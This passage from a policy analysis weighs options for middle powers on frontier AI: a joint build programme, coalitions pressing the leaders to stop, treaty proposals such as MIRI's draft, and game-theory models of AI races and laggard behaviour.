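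*A Blueprint* projects that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, and the cluster of chips behind it another $20.6 billion. These sums are not comparable with Leicht's total, which covers a whole developer, but the two proposals differ in scale. *A Blueprint* relies on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or about 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary. According to Brookings, the European Commission opened the tender for these centres only on 30 July 2026, so the 2027 date looks optimistic.

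*A Blueprint* proposes to make up for this partly through talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of them already work for American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to move. Citation counts also reflect years of published research more than recent experience training frontier models.

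The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) suspects that current methods may soon reach their limits, so it is less interested in copying the leaders than in joint research on alternatives, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. Partners would pay to use Europe's gigafactories and open their own computing centres in return. They would also offer the resulting technology to poorer countries, which now mostly choose between American and Chinese systems. This plan is much cheaper than Leicht's, but it depends on a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict, and ECFR expects even new methods to need a lot of computing power.

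Brookings proposes sharing major training runs, data and computing power so that companies and governments can build specialised systems for hospitals, railways and power grids. Governments would promise to buy these systems from one another, giving developers reliable customers. Although the programme does not seek parity at the frontier, it would probably still cost several hundred billion dollars, and existing European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, goes further and recommends a jointly governed "CERN for AI" with frontier-scale computing power.

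Any joint project also has to decide who holds the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. *A Blueprint* lists licensing, central operation and open release as possibilities. With central operation, every member depends on the country that hosts the computers, and a future host government could do to its partners what Washington did in June. Giving each member country its own copy would remove that danger but give thieves more places to steal the model from. Open release would end the dependence completely but would also give the model to everyone outside the coalition.

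*A Blueprint* answers that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the model from anyone. This protects somewhat against a collective decision, but not against a host government acting alone. The builders' distrust of foreign suppliers therefore also applies to their partners, though probably less strongly.

### Holding the coalition together

*A Blueprint* assumes that the coalition could keep buying American chips. The United States could withhold them, along with the AI coding agents the project would rely on at first. It could also retaliate by raising tariffs, sharing less intelligence or reducing its help for Ukraine.

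The United States could also buy off members of the coalition one at a time. Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. He would therefore begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea later. This would make the coalition more cohesive, but it would initially leave out South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking equipment, two of the best sources of pressure on the United States.

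Many analysts doubt that even a smaller coalition would hold. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) expects shifting groups of countries to cooperate on particular issues, because their interests and values differ too much for a lasting united front. Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) argues that middle powers continue to work with both superpowers despite distrusting them. As an example of American coercion, it cites Washington's threat to impose a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China.

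An AI project could meet similar resistance. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure AI supply chains. Under the draft, which Reuters reported in August 2026, recipients could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among allies. It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter.

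Leicht would use the coalition's chipmaking supplies as leverage. He also suspects that Washington would expect the project to fail, as earlier European ones did, and might not bother to stop the first chip deliveries. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj is sceptical of this leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but this has brought Europe more American pressure and very little influence, because the United States can retaliate in so many other areas.

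Even so, guywj thinks several countries might succeed together where the Netherlands could not. He would have them pool such supplies to negotiate for access first, and build a frontier model only if that failed. Either plan could collapse if the United States drew members away, but a coalition that negotiated first would learn this without spending $500 billion. If it held together, it could later build the model.

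The drawback of a joint project is delay. Leicht expects every six months of waiting to add about $100 billion to the price, as chips become scarcer and the leaders' coding agents improve. Two years of negotiation would then raise the price from $500 billion to $900 billion, and governments might need that long just to agree on a budget. In the EU, member states must agree unanimously to change the long-term budget or its sources of income, and Brookings expects legal challenges to any large new joint borrowing. Leicht's single fund would make later decisions quicker, but governments would still have to agree to create it.

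Brookings would prefer that the coalition not threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies at all, since this would invite the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It recommends stockpiling chips and designing software that can move between suppliers instead. Those measures would protect existing services for a while, but a frontier programme needs a steady supply of new chips, so Leicht's project could hardly manage without some kind of threat.

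### Another developer in the race

Critics also object that a joint programme would add one more developer to a dangerous race. *A Blueprint* replies that a multinational developer would be safer than a private company because it would not have to pursue short-term profit and several governments would oversee it. Its commitment to responsible development would attract researchers who are uneasy about their current employers, and other developers might have to build AI more carefully to avoid losing staff. Members would also gain more influence over international rules.

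The first part of this reply is plausible, since an owner that does not need to sell its model can test it for longer. But *A Blueprint* also urges governments to act quickly because the chance to catch up is disappearing, which discourages caution. The same concern is stronger for Leicht's version, because it would copy the leaders' methods and hire many of their staff.

A coalition that fell well short of the frontier would add little danger, but it would not give its members the security they wanted. The kind of coalition that would best address Leicht's fears would therefore also add the most to the shared danger.

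### Four scenarios from the Carnegie Endowment

Leicht's colleagues Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy doubt that one strategy suits every future. In October 2026 they described four, which depend on how fast AI advances and on the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives.

"Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large gap. A few companies make great advances with huge amounts of computing power and learn to prevent distillation, while the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the ability to restrict the best models and a reason to do so. This is close to the world in which Leicht thinks building might be necessary. But his colleagues suggest that some middle powers instead control something frontier developers need, or find another way to make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

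Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy also describe three other scenarios. In "Tiered Access", progress is slow and the gap is large, so the best strategy is presumably to qualify for a high tier of access. In the other two, the gap is small, so countries can get good models cheaply and should gain most by putting them to use. This is more urgent in "Transform or Die", where progress is fast, than in "Adopt for Advantage", where it is slow. Because the world could move between scenarios, they look for strategies that would work in several. They judge that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost all the scenarios, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

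Joint building does not fit any of the four well. A large gap gives middle powers the strongest reason to own a frontier model, but it also means the leaders have knowledge and chips that a newcomer cannot easily get. A small gap makes catching up more realistic but less useful. Building is most attractive when the gap is still small enough to close but is about to widen, which is why *A Blueprint* and Leicht both so strongly emphasize acting early.

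### Which premise matters most

A supporter of building who rejected the first premise, that the best systems confer decisive power, would decide against building whatever the United States did, because a state could then manage with models somewhat behind the frontier. Someone who rejected the second premise, that the United States is unreliable, would hold off only as long as the state could buy the frontier AI it still needed. Someone who rejected the third premise would still build, but would try a cheaper method, as ECFR suggests. Someone who accepted all three premises but thought the coalition would fail might also decide against building, but only because the attempt would be futile.

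The first premise affects both how likely a country is to need its own model and how much it would lose without one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the frontier proves decisive and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States cuts its allies off. If a joint project has a 20% chance of success, the chance that it is both needed and successful is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 4.8%. A $500 billion project would then be justified on these grounds alone only if it would prevent a loss of more than $10 trillion, roughly half the EU's annual output. A loss that large is conceivable if frontier AI brings lasting dominance, but not if countries without it would only have slightly less efficient companies.

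Leicht told 80,000 Hours that, to persuade him to start the project, governments would have to want it and the trade of data centres for access would have to fail, for example because the United States stopped chips from reaching even its allies' data centres. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips does not meet the second condition, because it added licence requirements for five countries, none of which belongs to the coalition he has in mind.

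## The case for abstaining together and pressing the leaders to stop

A country that stays out of frontier AI on its own saves money and adds no hazard, but it remains exposed to whatever the leaders build. In the payoff table used earlier, persuading the leaders to stop was worth three times as much to a smaller actor as staying out alone. To get that larger gain, supporters of collective restraint want other countries to use their trade, their chip supplies and, as a last resort, force to make the leaders stop too.

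The most detailed plan comes from Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, writing for the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI.

### Three ways a superpower race could end

Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI then also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. They expect a race between superpowers to end in one of three ways:

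1. One superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
2. Humans lose control of the AI, and go extinct or permanently lose power.
3. The superpower that is behind attacks before it is too late, and a major war follows.

The same growing lead also causes the war. A government that sees its rival getting further ahead knows that waiting means total defeat, so it has a reason to attack while it still can.

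Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a similar list and add ways war could start even if no state had an unstoppable lead. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win. A secret cyberattack might have crippled one of them without its knowing. A nuclear state that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it "deeply uncertain" whether AI could ever give one state a decisive strategic advantage, but warns that fear of one may still tempt America's adversaries into preventive conflict.

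Amadori and his co-authors are less sure what would happen if progress stalled before AI could automate AI research. They still worry that weaker systems could undermine nuclear deterrence or manipulate people on a large scale.

### The "Vassal's Wager"

The "Vassal's Wager" of backing one superpower pays off only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war on the way, and then treats its ally well. If the chances of these are 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, the wager pays off about 27% of the time. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron later changed its mind.

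Forethought recommends something close to this wager. In its essay on how middle powers can avoid "getting trounced", it advises them to help the United States beat China and to use America's need for that help to bargain for protection. The United Arab Emirates' experience suggests that such bargains can work. The country gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for American models and data centres, and Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

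But the Emirates can bargain because American companies want their money and energy now. Amadori and his co-authors expect middle powers to lose this influence once companies in the superpowers have automated much of the economy. They disagree with Forethought about whether a promise made before superintelligence would bind whoever owns the superintelligence afterwards. Stafford and Trager's pact has the same weakness, because it also depends on such a promise being kept.

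### The proposed agreement

Under the plan, members would stop dangerous AI research at home and accept inspection. The other clauses deal with countries that refuse to join.

Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for such controls. The import restrictions would also hurt members, whose companies could lose American models for years while the United States stayed outside, compared with under three weeks during the Fable suspension.

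As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would publish their red lines in advance and act together, so that outsiders knew what to expect and no member faced retaliation alone.

Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim the right to use force against it in self-defence. The United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but governments disagree about how far that covers attacks that have not happened yet. A treaty cannot remove the rights of states that never signed it. The clause would warn outsiders of the members' intentions, but it would not by itself make a strike on an American or Chinese data centre lawful.

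The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to join without angering the superpowers or giving up much.

The hope is that each new member would make it more damaging to stay outside the coalition, until a superpower saw that it could badly weaken its rival by joining first. Whether this would work depends on what the superpowers want. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it could be sure that the other would. If so, the coalition would mainly have to provide inspections and reassurance. If the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, each side would keep racing even if it knew the other had stopped, so the coalition would need penalties heavy enough to outweigh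 the gains from winning.

### Who could reach 20%?

Approximate figures for 2025, at market exchange rates, show that population is the harder condition:

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same, with India | 34% | 27% |
| The same, with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria instead of India | 35% | Just under 20% |

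The rich democracies would therefore need India or at least five large developing countries. The EU is almost as important for the GDP condition. Without it, India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Australia, Mexico and Indonesia would together only just reach 20%.

Neither threshold measures control over chips. The coalition with India would include the Dutch maker of lithography machines, South Korean memory producers and Japanese equipment suppliers, but it would lack Taiwan and its chipmaker, TSMC. Taiwan would find it especially hard to join an embargo on the United States because it depends on American arms and political support against China. Most of the coalition's rich members also rely on the United States for their defence.

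### Starting with the superpowers instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would start with the leading countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so they want the rest of the world to join or be denied the necessary chips.

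The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold used earlier to identify frontier developers. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the proposed limit. The ban would therefore rule out frontier systems and many of the cheaper national models that other writers recommend as a fallback. Countries could keep running existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

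Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A smaller group would need about two years to reach the banned level. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit, because the computing needed for a given capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much after four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research too, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

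The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, wherever it took place. Sales of chipmaking machines between members would also need the council's consent, so China could stop ASML from supplying South Korea. Middle powers would give up much of the leverage that the other plan relies on. In return, the superpowers would accept the same limits on training as everyone else, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

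| | Middle-power agreement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Countries with 20% of world GDP and population | The United States and China |
| Who faces pressure first | The superpowers | Countries that stay outside |
| Main source of pressure | Embargoes by many smaller economies | Control of chips by both superpowers |
| Main obstacle | Superpowers can retaliate | Superpowers must want to stop |

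### Can a treaty work without everyone?

MIRI argues that an agreement to stop can work even if some countries stay out, provided the members control the chips. If the United States, China and their close allies belonged, an outsider would find it very hard to make advanced chips, because so few companies supply each step of production. Its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would check how their own chips were being used, so the outsider could not secretly rent them. They would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research abroad.

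Countries that joined would get access to shared computing clusters for permitted uses, and poorer members would get technical help and money toward monitoring costs. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services, then sanctions, cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the seizure or destruction of their hardware.

MIRI admits that outsiders could still hire researchers who wanted to escape the ban, host projects that members had forbidden, or develop algorithms that needed fewer chips. It points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries deal with a dangerous programme, but North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, so an AI treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one has. The concentration of chipmaking is better evidence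 for MIRI's view, because no country makes leading AI chips entirely by itself, whereas North Korea could produce its own plutonium.

An easy exit makes governments more willing to sign, but it also gives the remaining members less time to react. Under MIRI's draft, a departing member would spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face action if it then raced for superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider acquired enough chips to match the leading members and started to build, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

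Miotti, who co-wrote the middle-power plan, has since moved closer to MIRI's approach. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti called on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead an international prohibition. The participating countries would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. This approach avoids having to coerce the United States, but only if Washington can be persuaded.

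The two plans could also help each other. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China plausible because each could bring in its allies, but warns that this may become harder if more countries develop advanced AI or drift away from both powers. In that case, if a group of middle powers had already agreed on rules, the superpowers would not have to negotiate with each country separately.

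### Free riders and retaliation

If the leaders stopped, every country would benefit, including those that had done nothing to bring it about. Suppose a country would gain 6 if they stopped, but would lose 2 by joining the coalition pressing them to do so, and its membership would raise the coalition's chance of success by ten percentage points. Joining would gain it only 0.6 on average, less than the 2 it would lose, so it would stay out. If every government reasoned this way, the coalition would never form, even though all of them might want it to succeed.

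The proposed answer is to penalize countries that stay out. In this example, trade restrictions that left outsiders worse off by more than 1.4 would make joining the better choice. The entry threshold also helps, since nobody bears the full burden until enough others have signed. But the United States could punish countries for joining, and for many of them losing American trade or military protection would be worse than losing trade with the coalition.

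Washington could also negotiate with members one at a time and reward whichever left first. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the plan an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps" and great rewards for defection. One of the plan's authors, answering a similar criticism, accepted that the first version did not address this danger and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also make governments more afraid to join.

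Leicht also thinks the plan misjudges what governments want. They are short of money and influence, and he expects them to resent advice to use both for a global cause when they could be strengthening their economies and their defences against AI misuse. But he says countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain might try to stop the leaders if the next few years went badly enough, even though it would be "economically suicidal".

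### Pressure that comes too late

Amadori and his co-authors expect the superpowers to develop domestic chip supply chains within a few years, which would remove the coalition's strongest means of pressure. An export ban would also take effect slowly, because the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power and its data centres would keep running after deliveries stopped.

The ban would also hurt the United States more than China, because the Netherlands already withholds its most advanced lithography machines from China. American officials would probably see the ban as help for Beijing and would be less willing to stop. The coalition would have to put comparable pressure on China through other trade.

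The authors reply that an early coalition could rely on diplomacy and economic pressure. They expect a superpower to accept "staggering temporary costs" for a chance of total victory once it believes superintelligence is within reach. An embargo may therefore no longer be enough by the time the danger is obvious, which is when governments are most likely to risk one.

The alternative would be force. The same author who answered the criticism about defectors hoped that economic measures would slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent. He thought this had a good chance of working. But the group's earlier paper casts doubt on the strongest deterrent available, the nuclear weapons that some middle powers hold. Any nuclear red line against AI research would be vague, and there would be no small first step in enforcing it. McNamara's objection to small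 nuclear forces also applies, since a country that attacked American data centres would risk its own destruction.

*The Closing Window* partly answers doubts about enforcement by arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably also be worried enough to act against others. This argument fits MIRI's plan better, because the United States and China would be giving up programmes they value highly. A middle power with no frontier programme gives up much less by signing, so its signature is weaker evidence that it would fight. *The Closing Window* also warns that active conflict could increase the pressure to build more advanced AI, in which case the coalition would have sped up the race it meant to stop.

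### Members with different fears

Some governments might join the coalition because they fear extinction, and others because they fear living under an all-powerful United States or China. Either motive is welcome under the plan, though the coalition needs deep conviction among its members. According to the plan, a government would be hard to bribe if it expected even a successful superintelligence to end its independence.

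That is true only as long as the government doesn't believe any promise of protection. A credible offer of access and security could win over a country that mainly feared domination, but it would not address a fear of extinction. India, which the coalition might need to reach 20% of the world's population, could also decide that the economic growth it expected from AI was worth the risk.

### Why the danger has to be near

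Collective pressure is worth its cost only if it prevents something terrible. Suppose embargoes and retaliation cost the coalition that includes India 5% of its output for three years, or about $6 trillion. If the pressure lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 22 million lives on average among the members' own 2.2 billion people, at about $270,000 each. If it lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a point, each life would cost about $27 million, more than rich governments normally pay to save one.

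The plan also depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it were twenty years away, the superpowers would probably have their own chip supply chains long before the coalition's pressure was needed, and an embargo now would impose large costs for an uncertain delay. If it were a few months away, an embargo would be too slow. The plan works best if the danger is close enough to frighten governments but far enough off for a chip shortage to matter.

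Abstaining alone requires no such forecast. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can still conclude that a frontier programme would be a poor investment. It could sensibly refuse both to build a frontier system and to join an embargo against those who build one.

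## What models and an experiment say about racing from behind

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms every team. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit this model with first formalising the "race to the bottom" on AI safety. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger.

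Extra teams matter because they tend to shrink the leader's margin. Suppose each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. With two teams, the best leads the second by a third on average. With five, it leads by only a sixth, so it has less room to be careful. But this reasoning applies poorly to a smaller actor that everyone knows is far behind, because adding a sixth team at the bottom doesn't change the gap at the top.

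In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gets a similar result for equal competitors. Each developer gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds.

| Number of developers | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% (the maximum allowed) | 81% |

In these figures, the total danger at any given speed is the same however many developers there are, so the whole increase comes from each developer racing harder. The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. The developers in Gan's model are also identical, so a fourth is a full contender for first place. The result therefore applies to a coalition that catches up, and much less to one that trails.

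### How bad a disaster must be before a laggard takes care

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a leader and a laggard, that each choose once between "racing" and "pausing". The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced and no chance if it paused.

"Pausing" is a misleading term, because a pausing state still works on superintelligence and may build it first. It gives up some speed for safety, so "careful" describes it better. In the equations, one of the two states always builds superintelligence. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a careful one, although the paper presents its results as support for a moratorium.

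The result depends on the size of the leader's advantage, the capability gap, and on four other quantities:

- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- **C** is the cost of losing control, measured in safe wins. Both states bear it, whoever caused the disaster.
- **s** is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85.
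- **σ** measures uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the capability gap decides who wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)). A state that races against a careful rival also gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues then find the value of C at which the laggard is indifferent between racing and taking care. Beside a careful leader, it takes care if

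C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1.

Beside a racing leader, it takes care if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1.

Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states behave alike. Racing against a careful leader raises this to 38%. The laggard's expected payoff from racing is then 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.12 from taking care. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 3.6, so the laggard races unless it thinks the harm from losing control would be at least about 3.6 times the benefit of a safe win.

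If the leader races, the threshold rises to about 16.4. The leader will probably win, and its win would carry a 15% risk of disaster. If the laggard takes care, its chance of winning drops from 12% to 3%, while the overall chance of disaster falls only from 15% to 14.6%.

The leader has thresholds of its own. At the same gap, it takes care beside a careful laggard whatever the value of C, and beside a racing one if C is above about 1.4. This gives three possible outcomes:

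| Cost of losing control (C) | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Races | Races |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Takes care | Races |
| Above 3.6 | Takes care | Takes care |

Roussel and colleagues call the middle case "Subversion". If the leader is cautious, the laggard has a chance to overtake it, so persuading only the leader to slow down would not be enough.

But when there is no gap and C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state takes care if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. With these numbers, the dilemma disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. A laggard further behind than that either races even when it is certain that the leader will take care, or faces a leader that takes care whatever it expects the laggard to do.

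Lower stakes make the laggard more careful. Halving W reduces the laggard's two thresholds from 3.6 and 16.4 to 1.3 and 7.7. Doubling σ has a similar effect, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning less.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move them towards mutual care. They cite the new AI safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. But a government can take a risk seriously without thinking that avoiding it matters 3.6 times as much as winning. The 15% risk is also a judgement, drawing on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

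### Adding the option of staying out

These thresholds do not show whether a laggard should choose not to develop AI, because both states develop it in every case and pay nothing to do so. Suppose the laggard could also stay out, and that a programme cost k, expressed as a fraction of the value of a safe win. A k of 0.02 would then be 2% of that value.

If the laggard stays out, the leader is certain to win. With W at 1, the laggard then gets 0 if the leader is careful and −0.15C if the leader races. If C is 1 and the gap is 0.5, a laggard that competes has a 0.67% chance of winning when both behave alike.

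Beside a racing leader, the laggard does best to race too if it develops at all. Whoever wins brings a 15% risk, so the danger is the same as if it had stayed out. All it gains is its own chance of a safe win, 0.0067 × 0.85, or about 0.006. Beside a careful leader, racing raises its chance of winning to 2.9%. Each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70 on average, so the gain is about 0.021. If k is higher than that, forgoing is the dominant choice. The required cost is much higher in a closer race:

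| Capability gap | Most the laggard gains if the leader races | Most it gains if the leader takes care |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

Forgoing is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the leader does, when k exceeds the figure in the right-hand column. For this to hold for a state level with the leader, the programme must cost more than 57% of the value of a safe win. If the state were sure that the leader would race, a cost above 43% of that value would keep it out.

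Leicht estimates that a programme would cost $500 billion. At a gap of 0.5, spending that much would be a mistake, whatever the leader did, if a safe win were worth less than about $24 trillion. If the leader were sure to race, the programme would pay only if a safe win were worth more than about $88 trillion, roughly three-quarters of the world's annual output. A government might value a win that highly if it expected the loser to be at the winner's mercy.

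The gap itself is harder to interpret because it combines computing power, research progress and economic size into one number, and the model gives no way to convert 0.5 into months or dollars. Its importance also depends on σ. If σ doubles to 0.2, the same laggard has a 7.6% chance of winning instead of 0.67%, and forgoing is dominant only if k exceeds about 0.10. Greater uncertainty therefore makes careful development more attractive than racing, but it also makes trying more attractive than staying out.

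The size of the prize, W, also matters a lot. With σ back at 0.1, halving W cuts the required cost from 0.021 to 0.006.

Greater danger strengthens the case for forgoing only up to a point. When C is low, raising it makes racing less attractive, so a smaller cost is enough to keep the laggard out. Once C passes about 23, a careful programme becomes more valuable as C rises, because it might win in place of a reckless leader. At C = 100, a careful programme gains 0.024 when the leader races, so a cost of 0.021 would no longer make forgoing dominant.

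This is the most favourable version of the argument that a responsible latecomer would make the world safer. It works only because the race ends when somebody wins, so a careful winner completely removes the danger from the leader. If the leader could still build its own superintelligence afterwards, the gain would shrink or disappear. Roussel and colleagues say their model leaves out this possibility.

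The model also counts only the winner's carelessness as a source of danger, so a losing programme adds none, even if it has an accident or thieves steal its work. With C at 1, a 1% chance that a losing programme causes a disaster would be like adding 0.01 to its cost. At a gap of 0.5, that would be almost half the cost needed to make forgoing dominant.

### Which laggards gamble

In the model with free development, a laggard becomes more willing to race as it falls further behind. When the leader is careful, the laggard's threshold rises from about 1.6 at no gap to 3.6 at a gap of 0.2, and approaches 4.2 for a hopeless laggard. A hopeless laggard has little to gain from racing, but it also has almost nothing to lose, because development is free and it wins so rarely that it is unlikely to cause a disaster by winning. Even a small programme cost would make it give up.

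*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer contest in which states can give up. Two states learn about a new technology over time, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, build a safer but weaker version, or build the strongest version it can. The strongest version is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

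What the laggard does depends on how far behind it is and how much it dreads the leader's victory, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. A laggard far behind has little to gain from compromising on safety, so it does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A laggard that could accept losing does not use one either. The danger comes from a capable laggard that regards its rival's victory as terrible and has a realistic chance of winning, but only by taking risks. The leader may then take more risks in response. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without taking those risks.

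In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. Most middle powers have two reasons not to cut corners on AI, because they trust the United States, as Britain does, and they are far behind. Neither reason would apply to a coalition that had stopped trusting the United States and nearly reached the frontier as a result.

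The most dangerous moment for a joint programme would therefore come just before it caught up. If its members stopped then because they ran out of money or patience, they would have taken that risk without gaining the security they wanted.

Making a technology safer can also increase total risk in this model, because although each version becomes less risky, a state may then use a riskier version that it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and colleagues find that once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce total risk, and that this point comes sooner when enmity is high. Sharing safety knowledge with a laggard that is still developing the technology could therefore increase the danger. This problem doesn't arise if the laggard has really stopped, so safety knowledge is better offered as a reward for restraint than given to everyone.

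States also need to judge how far behind they are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the more teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, conclude that for military technology, public information is less risky overall than private information, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely. When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win.

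Openness should therefore usually favour restraint by a smaller actor that is well behind. A government that could see the true gap would be less likely to spend heavily on a programme with little chance of success. But the exception may apply if frontier AI gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's conduct has a larger effect on safety relative to the winner's. The models disagree about the loser's effect, which matters to anyone deciding whether to stay out. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, a programme that finishes last mostly wastes money, but if a failed programme can cause one too, every country that builds adds to the shared danger, even one with little chance of winning.

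### Whether the leaders would slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the better of the two firms' systems gets ahead of that research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms would choose "pacing" without a government forcing them to. Pacing means keeping the frontier level with safety research.

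When the firms are unequal, the follower in the pacing strategy develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. If the leader waits, both firms then continue together at a safe pace. If safety research is too far behind, the leader will lose too much by waiting and will race instead.

The follower has no reason to stop because its development costs nothing, raises its profits and creates no danger while it remains behind the leader. Slowing down might even be harmful, since the leader would have to wait longer and would find waiting less attractive. But a smaller state or company would have to spend heavily on its programme, and a careless programme could cause an accident even if it wasn't the best in the world.

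Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of danger. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which a rival's progress reduces them. They summarise the danger of racing from the safety line as a single disaster rate:

| Disaster rate | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
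| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

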